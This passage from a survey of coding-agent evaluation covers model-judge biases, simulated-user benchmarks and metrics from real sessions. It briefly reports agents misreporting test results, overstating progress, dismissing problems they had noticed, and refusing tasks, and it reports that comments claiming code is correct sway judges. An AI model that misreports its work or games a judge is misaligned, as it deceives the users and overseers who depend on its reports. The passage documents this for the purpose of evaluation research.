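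| Tolerated difference | GPT-3.5-turbo, kappa | GPT-4-turbo, kappa | Claude 3 Haiku, kappa | Random scores that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 28% |
| 2 points | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 44% |
| 3 points | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 58% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's kappa rises from 0.38 to 0.64 although none of its scores change. With a tolerance of three points, a 4 and a 10 both agree with a human score of 7. A judge this imprecise can't be used to decide whether a single answer is good enough. Averaging over 500 answers mostly cancels random errors, but not a consistent preference for one model's style. Sivapiran and Uddin's largest gain from further training was 1.11 points, so a preference that adds one point could account for most of it. The pilot also had only one annotator, so GPT-3.5-turbo's lead over GPT-4-turbo may reflect that person's habits.

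### Order, labels and length

A judge with good average agreement can still be consistently wrong about a certain kind of patch. The most detailed audit for software engineering is *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), which tested judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks. The judges had to choose the better answer in each pair. One answer was correct and the other incorrect, so the audit concerns correctness.

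Changing only the order of the two programs made a large difference to the judges' accuracy. On code generation, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the correct program 61% of the time when it came first and 44% when it came second. Qwen3-4B did better when the correct program came second, choosing it 75% of the time, compared with 68% when it came first. No single correction would work for both models, so evaluators need to show each pair in both orders and either average the results or count a changed verdict as a tie.

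Zhao and colleagues also added notes about the answers without changing the code. One note described the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B then chose the first program 93% of the time when it was correct and 92% when it was wrong, so the code hardly affected its choice. A larger GPT model was less easily swayed but far from immune. When it had to choose between two unit tests, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% if a note attributed the correct one to a well-known model. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure for a different note, but its table of results gives 61.0% for that one.)

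The effect of length depends on the judge. A note describing the correct program as part of a long, detailed response reduced the GPT model's accuracy on code generation from 80% to 70%. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) lengthened the code itself by adding a function that the program never calls. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Python programs then fell by 7.0 percentage points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate for incorrect ones rose by 6.7 points. An unused function can't affect correctness, but it is a fair reason for a lower grade in a quality review. To account for this, *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, counts as bias only the difference between how often the judge and human raters prefer the longer answer.

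### Comments and names

Moon and colleagues also made several other changes that do not affect a program's behaviour. Adding a comment stating that the code was correct raised the share of incorrect Java programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 15% to 35%. Comments describing a different task reduced the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 87% to 60%. Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict did not remove these effects.

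The researchers also replaced variable names with random letters, after which Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 31% of the incorrect Python programs instead of 19%. A correctness judge should not be affected by variable names, but a readability judge should give code with random names a lower score, so evaluators have to choose tests that suit the quality they want to measure.

*Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) ran such a test for readability on a much newer judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. It applied 13 kinds of change that make code harder to read, and the model's score moved in the right direction for 95.5% of the Java changes and 92.7% of the Python changes. This shows that the model detects such damage, but not that it weighs it correctly. Wang and Barr, who propose a competing measure, report that frontier models score code with subtle defects too highly.

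### Preference for a judge's own family

Judges may also favour code from their own model family. Crupi and colleagues found a statistically detectable preference only in GPT-4-turbo, and it was negligible. GPT-4-turbo showed a larger difference on human code, accepting 53% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 72% of all correct Java functions. Problem difficulty may explain part of this gap, because the human functions covered every problem, while the models' correct functions probably came mostly from easier ones. Still, a judge that is harsher on human code would make golden patches look worse than they are.

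Evidence from outside programming suggests that hiding the author's name is not enough to stop a model judge from favoring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than other judges ranked them, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which have no writing style. The models showed no preference for their own selections when they judged blind, but labels such as "your own" brought the preference back, even when the labels were false. Judges probably respond to style as well as to labels, and code keeps its style after an evaluator removes the name.

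A judge may also rate its own model family's code highly because that code is better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses. *PRIMEAPE* uses human labels and judges from other families to separate code quality from family preference. Suppose a judge prefers its own family's answer in 60% of pairs, while people prefer that answer in 50% and the other judges in 53%. The judge's rate is 10 points above people's and the other judges' rate is 3 points above, so the judge's family preference is 7 points. By this measure, most judges in that benchmark favoured related models.

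### A checking procedure

These results suggest the following steps for a judge of code quality.

1. **Draw a large enough sample.** It should include patches from several models and some golden patches. With 100 patches, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.58 runs from about 0.42 to 0.75, and with 400 it runs from 0.50 to 0.67. If only 5% of patches fail a criterion, a random 100 will contain about five failures. The evaluator should then add more failing patches and weight the results to match their real frequency.
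2. **Have two people grade every patch independently.** They should not see the model's name, the judge's verdict or each other's grades, and a third person can settle disagreements. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) is a good example, with three annotators comparing 100 pairs of working patches in balanced order. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* plans to save time by showing annotators the models' labels, but warns that this may influence them. It will therefore report how often they override a label.
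3. **Report each criterion separately.** For each one, readers need the agreement between people, the agreement between the judge and people, and the shares of good patches rejected and bad patches accepted.
4. **Change the patches and grade them again.** Swapping the order or adding a comment that praises the code should not affect the result, while replacing `chargeable_days` with `a` should lower a readability score. The judge should also grade some unchanged patches twice. If it reverses 6% of those verdicts and 15% after the added comment, only about 9 points are due to the comment.
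5. **Add a judge from another family.** People can then concentrate on the patches that divide the judges. *SecProbe* did this with two runs of the same model, which differed by more than 20 points out of 100 on 41 of 353 patches, and experts found 29 of those 41 incomplete. Two judges can share a mistake, though, so people should also check some patches on which they agree.
6. **Repeat the check whenever the judge changes.** In *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for web development, Claude Opus 4.5's scores had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with human scores, but agreement dropped substantially with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. A new prompt or effort setting also counts as a change, since *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites evidence that extra reasoning affects judges differently across model families. The evaluator can reuse the human grades, but should choose prompts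 on one half of the sample and measure agreement on the other. Older patches need regrading too, or a more lenient judge will look like progress in the coding agents.

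## Testing agents in conversation with simulated users

Rubrics and model judges usually grade a finished patch, but many developers start with an incomplete request and work out the rest with the agent. Suppose a librarian writes that late fees look too high. The code no longer subtracts the three-day grace period, but the librarian blames the daily rate. After the agent fixes the bug, the librarian asks for a separate rate for DVDs, then notices that the agent changed a settings file and asks for the old version back.

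A one-shot task tests none of this, because the agent can't ask which fees are too high, nobody misleads it about the cause, and it never has to change its own code in response to a new requirement or a correction.

Replaying the developer's messages from a recorded session doesn't work, because each message responds to what the original agent did. If the developer complained that the original agent changed a settings file, the complaint makes no sense when a new agent leaves that file alone. Evaluators therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the developer and reacts to each agent's work.

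### Designing the conversation

An evaluator has to decide what information the simulated user has, when it reveals each fact, how it phrases its messages, how to judge the agent's work and when the session ends. Five benchmarks from 2026 make these choices differently.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE Atlas and DeepSWE and gave the full description to the simulated user instead of the agent. This simulated user opens with a vague request, inspects the code after each change and raises one missing requirement at a time. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions. Its simulated user speaks only when the agent's work calls for something the real user said.

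*SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the user's expertise on 30 long tasks, from a non-coder to a software architect. Each user has a confidence score that changes with the agent's work. If the score reaches zero, the session ends, as though the user had switched to another product. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) uses three roles: a precise critic, a vague requester and someone who changes their mind about the goal. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the facts a user may mention but varies the phrasing from turn to turn.

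| Benchmark | How information comes out | Persona | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserSWE | from a fixed pool, most serious failure first | eight, changing between turns | tests after every turn |
| SWE-Interact | one requirement at a time, after inspecting the code | terse senior developer | original tests and rubrics, on the final code |
| SWE-Together | recorded requests, when the agent's work triggers them | the recorded user | model judge with a fixed rubric, on the final code |
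| SWE-Journey | subtask by subtask | four levels of expertise | tests when the user thinks a stage is done, and at the end |
| SWE-DIVE | next subtask depends on progress | three roles | original tests, at the end |

SWE-Interact, SWE-Journey and SWE-DIVE base their personas on SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents.

Whether a session counts as a success can depend on when the tests are run. In one SWE-DIVE session, the agent's first reply contained a one-line change that appears to match the merged fix. The simulated user, playing the vague requester, asked whether the change covered every combination of inputs. The agent then restructured much of the module and broke 10 of the 13 tests that had passed before. SWE-DIVE tests only the final code, so the session failed. UserSWE would probably have recorded a success after the first reply and stopped. Stopping there would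 have spared the agent a needless question, but real users can't consult hidden tests and do ask such questions.

### How UserSWE runs a session

UserSWE has 72 tasks from 42 repositories. Fifty are single-issue tasks converted from published benchmarks. The other 22 each contain two issues that a maintainer had linked, and the user raises the second only after the agent has fixed the first.

For each issue, the researchers prepare a precise and a vague description of the symptom, and a correct and a wrong theory about the cause. They freeze this pool before any agent runs and check that it doesn't include names introduced by the golden patch. During the session, the simulated user answers any direct question. If there is none, it raises the most serious failure that a user would notice, then other gaps in the main workflow, then edge cases.

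The eight personas differ in how clearly they describe the symptom and in what they think causes it. A librarian who describes it clearly would write that a book five days late costs 125 cents instead of 50, while a vague one would write that fees look too high. Either might offer no theory, correctly suspect the free days, or wrongly blame the daily rate. Of the two kinds of mistaken user, one drops the theory after a reasoned explanation and the other only after seeing evidence such as a test result.

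To find out how common each persona is, Wu and colleagues had a language model label 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. The table shows how users opened the 13,530 sessions that changed code. Another 1.3% fit none of the eight personas.

| Symptom | No theory | Correct theory | Mistaken, yields to an explanation | Mistaken, yields only to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 53.0% | 19.0% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
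| Vague | 22.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The researchers also measured how often users switch personas between turns. They use these rates to draw each task's sequence of personas in advance, so every agent faces the same changes. Mistaken users are therefore rare. Only 2.8% of openings contain a wrong theory, which would be about two of the 72 tasks. Some users adopt one later in the session, but UserSWE's overall scores are still a weak measure of how agents handle a user who is wrong.

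After every turn, the framework runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. A model called the Judge writes the verdict and the user's next message, and a Reviewer from another model family can rewrite both before they take effect. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol swap these roles between tasks. The Reviewer rewrote 40.9% of the Judge's decisions overall, but the rate was 62.4% when GPT-5.6 Sol was reviewing and 25.4% when Claude Opus 5 was.

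Both models are also among the 11 agents compared. The tests limit favouritism in the verdicts, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished only sixth. But Claude Opus 5 might still work more easily with a simulated user whose messages it would have written itself.

Like FrontierCode, UserSWE can adapt a test that rejects a valid solution. In one task, the agent's battery estimator worked but had a different name from the one in the golden patch. The rewritten test kept every expected value but found the function another way. UserSWE accepts a rewritten test only if it fails on the old code, passes on the agent's code without breaking the regression tests, and still checks the same behaviour in the Reviewer's judgement. About half (51.2%) of the requests to adapt a test succeeded.

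### The leader depends on the number of turns

The table shows the share of UserSWE tasks that the four best agents and the weakest one resolved within a given number of turns.

| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
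| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads after the first turn, Claude Opus 5 leads from the second turn to the sixth and shares the lead at the seventh, and GPT-6 Astra leads after the eighth. On a separate set of 42 one-shot tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 beat the other three leading models by at least 14 points, but that advantage disappears once users can reply.

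The final differences are small. GPT-6 Astra finishes one task ahead of Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 lost some tasks because it refused to attempt them. Scores after one turn are low partly because agents can't resolve the two-issue tasks until the user raises the second issue, which caps the score at that point at about 69%.

The discounted score rewards agents for finishing early. With a budget of $K$ turns, an agent that passes all the tests after $k$ turns scores

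$$\frac{K+1-k}{K},$$

and an agent that never passes them scores 0. The budget is eight turns for two-issue tasks and five for the others. With $K = 8$, success at turn 3 scores (8 + 1 − 3) ÷ 8 = 0.75, and success at turn 8 scores 0.125.

The discount makes it easier to tell agents apart. Of the 55 pairs of agents, 17 had significantly different discounted scores, while only 5 had significantly different final resolve rates. The uncertainty is still large, with 95% intervals of 0.55 to 0.72 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.48 to 0.64 for GPT-6 Astra.

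### What it costs to ask a question

A turn in which the agent doesn't edit the code counts as half a turn. Take a single-issue task with a budget of five.

| What the agent does | Turns counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses what the user wants and is right | 1 | 1.00 |
| Asks a useful question, then solves the task | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Guesses wrong, then solves the task | 2 | 0.80 |

If the agent guesses right with probability $p$, guessing earns 0.80 + 0.20$p$ on average. Asking is better only if $p$ is below one half, whatever the budget. This assumes that the agent always succeeds after its question is answered or on its second attempt.

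A developer might set the threshold for asking differently. Answering a question may take seconds, while rejecting a wrong patch requires reading it first, so asking could be worthwhile even when the agent is 80% sure. UserSWE penalizes two questions in separate turns as much as a wrong patch, so it also encourages agents to ask everything at once. The simulated user in SWE-Interact, by contrast, won't answer several unrelated questions together.

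A fixed budget also penalises an agent if the user simply has a lot to ask for. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replay recorded sessions with new agents and use the real user's effort as the baseline. They multiply the share of goals met by

$$\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1},$$

where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals after three messages and the real user had sent five, it scores 0.8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 1.2. The score counts messages, though, so a one-word approval costs as much as a long correction.

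### Why agents do worse in conversation

SWE-Interact gives the clearest comparison between conversational and one-shot tasks because it uses the same tests for both. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given the full description but only 26.7% in conversation, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%. Bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the causes of failure that a model identified. Another 12% were requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, so the agent was not at fault.

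The user's fussiness explains little of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user that gives the requirements when the agent asks, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved only 29.3% of the tasks. One possible reason for the remaining drop is that details the tests depend on get lost when a simulated user passes on the description.

In SWE-Journey, the persona matters much more. Averaged over 13 models, 78.5% of the tests for new features passed at the end when the user was a software architect, but only 23.0% when the user was a non-coder. Agents that got all the requirements at once, without a conversation, did worse than those working with the architect but better than those working with the other three personas.

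The tests are the same for every persona, so an agent also loses points for requirements that a non-coder never managed to express. The results therefore don't show that agents are three times as good at working with architects. The simulated users can also check whether the current code passes the tests for a subtask. An architect can turn a failed test into a precise correction, which may be why agents score higher in conversation with an architect than when they are given the complete description.

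SWE-Together measures how much steering an agent needs. A user message saying the work is wrong or incomplete counts as one correction, and a hint or sceptical question counts as 0.2 of a correction. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 corrections per session and passed 63% of the time, while MiniMax 2.7 needed 2.17 and passed 40%. Across seven models, the correlation between corrections and pass rates was −0.92.

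Wu and colleagues, who built SWE-Together, take this as support for the idea that stronger agents need less help. But users have more to correct when the code is wrong, so the two measures would be correlated even if the agents were equally good at working with people. Comparing the number of corrections only in successful sessions would reveal more about interaction quality.

The only SWE-DIVE results published so far come from a pilot with 11 tasks and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent resolved three or four tasks with each persona and three without a conversation. It broke previously passing tests in four or five tasks with each persona and in two without a conversation. The higher number is consistent with the case of the needless question, but the sample is too small to establish a pattern.

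### Whether simulated users behave like developers

All of these results depend on how a language model simulates a developer. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real chatbot users. A model described each user's behaviour, and the study sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster. On a measure where 0 means identical behaviour, two groups of real users with similar coding goals differed by 0.028. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulator closest to real users on coding, differed from them by 0.246.

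As a simulated user, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some behaviours well, such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative, but it wrote too few terse, commanding messages and too many greetings and thanks. The real conversations used for comparison were with a chatbot, and people may write differently to an agent that edits their files.

Raghavendra and colleagues cite several studies, including *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), as warnings that simulated users can be too cooperative and make agents look more successful than they are.

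*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on retail customer-service tasks. Tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so an evaluator can't correct the scores by subtracting a constant. Changing the model behind the simulated user also moved success rates by up to 9 points. Coding shows a similar effect. In SWE-Interact, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.6 points when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, but lost to it by 6.7 points when GPT-5.5 played the user. With 75 tasks per run, some of that reversal may be chance.

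SWE-WhatIf tests simulated users directly on coding sessions. Kim and colleagues took 89 recorded sessions and found actions the real user had objected to, such as committing a change too early. They then replayed each session with one agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. If the simulated user is realistic, the agent told to avoid them should usually score higher.

| Simulator design | Similarity to real replies (0 to 100) | Careful agent wins |
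|---|---|---|
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3% |

Only the SWE-WhatIf result is clearly better than chance. In 96% of its replays, the SWE-Together user at least once let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in, usually because no recorded message fitted the new situation. In 70% of its replays, the SWE-Interact user asked for work that the real user had never requested. Kim and colleagues designed the best-performing simulator, and SWE-Interact was not meant to imitate particular people. Still, a benchmark that can't distinguish these two agents is a poor measure of interaction quality.

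### How far the safeguards help

The designers of these benchmarks have three main answers to the objection.

UserSWE freezes the user's information, so no agent gets an easier task because its simulated user happened to know more. But the simulated user may still be unrealistic, and an unrealistic user may suit some agents better than others. When Wu and colleagues replaced UserSWE's changing personas with a user who was always clear and correct, GPT-6 Astra's discounted score rose by 0.076, while Kimi K3's fell by 0.042. They tested only 50 tasks, so part of the difference could be chance.

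Calibrating the personas on real sessions makes the mix of simulated users more realistic. In the sessions behind UserSWE, only 0.72% of users stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row on the same issue, so a simulator that always behaves this way represents very few real users. However, calibration covers only the behaviors the researchers chose to label. UserSWE matches how often users are vague or mistaken, but not how often they are impatient or stop reading the agent's explanations.

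Validators check each of the simulated user's messages before the agent sees it. SWE-Journey's validator looks for unnatural language or information the user shouldn't have, and sends faulty messages back for rewriting. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark for assistants that use online services, tested a similar step, and people preferred the corrected message in 63.3% of 120 pairs. UserSWE also had people review simulated messages for every task, which took 50 hours in total.

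These checks make individual messages more plausible, but simulated users can still be too much alike. In SWE-Together, four annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of sessions and chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. Yet in the study by Mehri and colleagues, a simple classifier told real users from simulated ones with at least 91% accuracy for every simulator. The two studies used different simulators, and SWE-Together's simulated user follows a real person's messages closely. People comparing two sessions at a time would also struggle to notice that simulated users as a group are too polite.

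The mix of users can change which agent ranks first. Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 replayed tasks. GPT-6 Sol came first when the user's opening request was detailed, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first when it was brief. Each group had only about 30 tasks, but the result suggests that evaluators should report scores for each type of user as well as the average. A team that writes detailed requests could then look up the results that apply to it.

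### Good communication rarely earns points

Four of the five benchmarks still measure success mainly by tests. UserSWE accounts for questions only by counting each one as half a turn, whether it is perceptive or pointless. In SWE-Journey, Claude Opus 5 asked the user for input in 55% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%. Their final test results were almost identical (52.2% and 51.5%), although a user might have strongly preferred one model to the other.

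Rubrics can cover communication only if the judge sees the conversation. SWE-Together's rubrics include goals such as explaining a change or answering a question, but the judge grades only the final state of the code, so an agent gets no credit for a clear explanation. Such goals made up about 35% of the goals that the reference patches failed to meet.

ToolTurns scores dialogue separately from task success, and the two scores can rank models very differently. Its dialogue rubric gives factual correctness 30% of the weight, so the dialogue score only partly measures communication.

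An agent's candour is the hardest quality to judge from these scores. SWE-Journey comes closest to measuring it, by running the tests when the simulated user believes a stage is finished. When that user was a non-coder, only 20.2% of the tests for new features passed at that point. The agents may have overstated their progress, but a non-coder is also less able to check the work. Deng and colleagues separately had a model check the agents' reasoning for problems that the agents noticed but dismissed without good reason. Qwen and DeepSeek models dismissed problems this way in about 16% of turns. This measure doesn't count towards the score, and it isn't available for closed models because their reasoning is hidden.

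UserSWE's audit flags agents that misreport test results, but a flag alone doesn't lower the score. In the SWE-DIVE session where the agent broke ten tests, the agent admitted in its last message that it couldn't run the full test suite. It would have received the same result if it had claimed that every test passed. An evaluator could measure honest reporting directly by planting an obstacle, such as a missing dependency, and adding a criterion that the agent must tell the user about it.

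## Reading interaction quality from real coding sessions

Evaluators who use records of real coding sessions don't have to simulate a developer. But real tasks rarely come with hidden tests or a rubric, so evaluators have to infer from the developer's actions how the session went.

| Measure | Definition | What it may reveal | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | share of suggestions the developer accepts | whether the output looks useful | habit, type of task, choice of model |
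| Survival | share of agent-written lines still there at commit or later | whether the code was worth keeping | unread code, changed plans |
| Corrections and rejections | share of messages that object to the agent's work | misunderstandings and faults | fussy users, new requirements |
| Follow-up requests | number of messages after the first | unfinished work | ambitious tasks, users who give up |
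| Ratings | stars the user gives | satisfaction | who bothers to rate, waiting time |
| Side-by-side votes | share of comparisons a model wins | preference between two answers | order, speed, length, appearance |

Acceptance is the easiest signal to record, but it reveals little about how much time developers spend on suggestions they reject. A developer can dismiss a bad one-line completion in a second but may need ten minutes to read and reject 300 lines. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a METR trial of early-2025 tools in which developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code generations. They believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had in fact added 19%. Developers can therefore be wrong even about whether AI saves them time, which is also a reason for caution about their ratings.

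Follow-up requests are ambiguous too. According to Cursor, about a third of one-message conversations with its cloud agents in June 2026 led to a pull request, compared with more than four-fifths of those with 12 or more turns. Developers merged 67% of the pull requests from the one-message conversations and 59% of those from the longer ones, so about 22% of the short conversations and at least 47% of the long ones produced merged code. The extra messages may have improved the work, or more of the short conversations may have been questions that didn't require code.

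### How SWE-chat collects and labels sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of real coding sessions. Developers install a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool saves each session to a branch of the project's repository, links it to the resulting commits and records which lines the agent wrote. The researchers' software searches GitHub for public repositories with these logs and removes personal data and passwords. The September 2026 release has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user messages.

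The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The sessions include no private company code, where agents may do better or worse.

Language models label each message's purpose and whether it objects to the agent's work. They also label how successful each session was and what type of user it involved, and several simulators draw their personas from these user types. To check the labels, two researchers agreed on definitions using 10 examples, then labelled 90 more separately and settled their disagreements. The table shows the researchers' agreement alongside the chosen models' accuracy on all 100 examples.

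| Label | Agreement between people | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the message | 75.6% | 76% |
| Objection or not | 94.4% | 79% |
| Kind of objection, if any | 88.9% | 67% |
| Type of user | 78.9% | 69% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that labels objections, is much less reliable than a second person. GPT-5.4 did better on both questions, but the researchers chose Qwen3.5-9B because it was far cheaper to run on whole transcripts.

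### Pushback and session success

Baumann and colleagues call these objections pushback and distinguish three kinds:

- a correction redirects the agent ("the grace period is three days, not two");
- a rejection refuses or undoes the work without offering an alternative ("put it back the way it was");
- a failure report says that something doesn't work ("DVD fees still come out as zero").

In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The first figure is uncertain because the model that labelled the messages got 21 of 100 test messages wrong. If that error rate holds across all the sessions, the true share could be anywhere from 25%, if every error wrongly counted a turn as pushback, to 67%, if every error missed real pushback.

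Pushback also isn't always a complaint about quality. The model is instructed to count a change of requirements as a correction, including "on second thought, skip the tests". Pushback rates vary by type of work too. Users pushed back on 74% of messages about user interfaces, so an agent used mainly for interface work may look worse than one used to explain code.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives each session a success score from 0 to 100, based on the conversation, a summary of the agent's actions and any commits. The score reflects whether the agent met the user's goals, how the session ended, how efficiently the agent worked, the quality of the code and the user's experience. The average was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. A session can therefore succeed even if the user repeatedly corrected the agent.

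The two human annotators ranked sessions similarly (a correlation of 0.76) but often gave different scores. Their absolute agreement was only 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score is therefore better for finding sessions worth reading than for comparing agents whose scores differ by only a few points. The researchers used it this way, reading the 50 sessions with the lowest scores. Many ended with an interruption before the agent delivered anything useful, and in others the agent did something unrelated to the request.

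Some of the worst sessions are missing from the dataset, because a developer who abandons all of the agent's work doesn't commit the log. If such sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

### How much agent code survives

Baumann and colleagues replay every edit in a session to find out which of the agent's lines ended up in the commit. They report two rates:

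$$\text{coding efficiency} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}}$$

$$\text{code survival rate} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{agent lines left when it finished}}$$

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 20 of them. It has written 120 lines, and 100 remain. If the developer commits 75 of those, coding efficiency is 62.5% (75/120) and the survival rate is 75% (75/100). Only coding efficiency penalises the agent for rewriting its own code.

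In the September data, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate 65.4%. Most of the loss came from people deleting the agent's lines before committing. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, the code had disappeared entirely in 92, rather than being kept in a different form. Both rates cover only the 47.7% of sessions that could be matched clearly to a commit.

Coding efficiency was only 44.3% in the April release. Agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, the number of sessions more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%.

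The different mix of agents can't explain the whole rise. Suppose efficiency stayed constant at $c$ for Claude Code and $o$ for the other agents, and that each agent's share of the code matched its share of sessions. Then

$$0.85c + 0.15o = 44.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.688c + 0.312o = 59.4,$$

which gives an impossible efficiency of 124% for the other agents. Another change was the growth of vibe coding, in which the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code. It rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Its efficiency is 9.1 points higher than that of sessions in which people and agents both write code, so a 30-point shift between the two would add only about 3 points.

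The remaining explanations are the new repositories and better agents, and we can't separate their effects using the two totals. Developers on the new projects may simply throw away less code. A fairer analysis would follow the same repositories over time and compare similar tasks done with the same coding tool before and after a new model is introduced.

### When survival misleads

Suppose the library's developer has two sessions with an agent. In the first, the agent writes 200 lines to handle DVD fees, and the developer commits them unread. The code charges some borrowers twice. In the second, the agent writes 200 good lines that send reminders by text message. The developer likes them, but the library has just decided to use email, so only 20 lines remain useful.

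| | DVD fees | Text reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code work? | no | yes |
| Developer's reply | "thanks" | "let's use email instead" |
| Survival rate | 100% | 10% |
| Pushback | none | correction |

The faulty code scores better on both survival and pushback. Measuring survival again a month later barely helps, because if a maintainer has fixed the double-charging bug by changing two lines, survival is still 99%.

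SWE-chat shows signs of this problem. Vibe coding had a higher survival rate than shared work (69.9% versus 62.6%), but vibe-coded commits introduced about three times as many security warnings per line, according to the static analysis tool Semgrep. A third of all the warnings came from a single rule about build settings, so the ratio may be a poor measure of serious vulnerabilities. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat high survival as evidence of careful work.

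An evaluator could ask developers why they deleted a large block of code, and record whether they opened the changed files before committing. Reviewers could also read a random sample of the code that developers kept.

### Combining ratings with predictions

Asking users directly avoids some of this guesswork, but few answer. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) report a response rate of about 5%. Their method, PULSE, also uses the sessions without ratings. They tested it on a web platform for the open-source coding agent OpenHands, with more than 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions.

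Each time the agent stops working, the user can rate it from one to five stars. A statistical model then learns to predict a session's average rating from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages, how many there were, and whether the agent pushed code to the shared repository. The estimate of average satisfaction for one version of the agent is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right),$$

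where $\bar{Y}$ is the average real rating and the two $\bar{f}$ terms are average predictions for unrated and rated sessions. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the predictions follow the real ratings closely. For example, suppose the real ratings average 4.1 and the model predicts 4.2 for those same sessions but 4.0 for the unrated ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (4.0 − 4.2) = 4.0.

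The researchers randomly assigned a version of the agent to each conversation, so differences in satisfaction are unlikely to come from differences between users. Satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1%. Summarising old messages sooner to save money had no clear effect.

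PULSE's intervals were on average 39.5% narrower than those from ratings alone, a gain that would normally require 2.7 times as many ratings. This is surprisingly large, because even with unlimited unrated sessions, a model whose predictions have a correlation $r$ with the ratings can shrink an interval only to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of its width. The best reported correlation was 0.29, which allows a reduction of about 4%, while a 39.5% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.8. If the model had been trained on some of the same ratings it was later used to analyse, its predictions for them would look too accurate and the intervals would be too narrow.

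The intervals also don't account for differences between people who rate and people who don't. If annoyed users leave without rating, the formula corrects for them only to the extent that their annoyance shows up in the 15 features.

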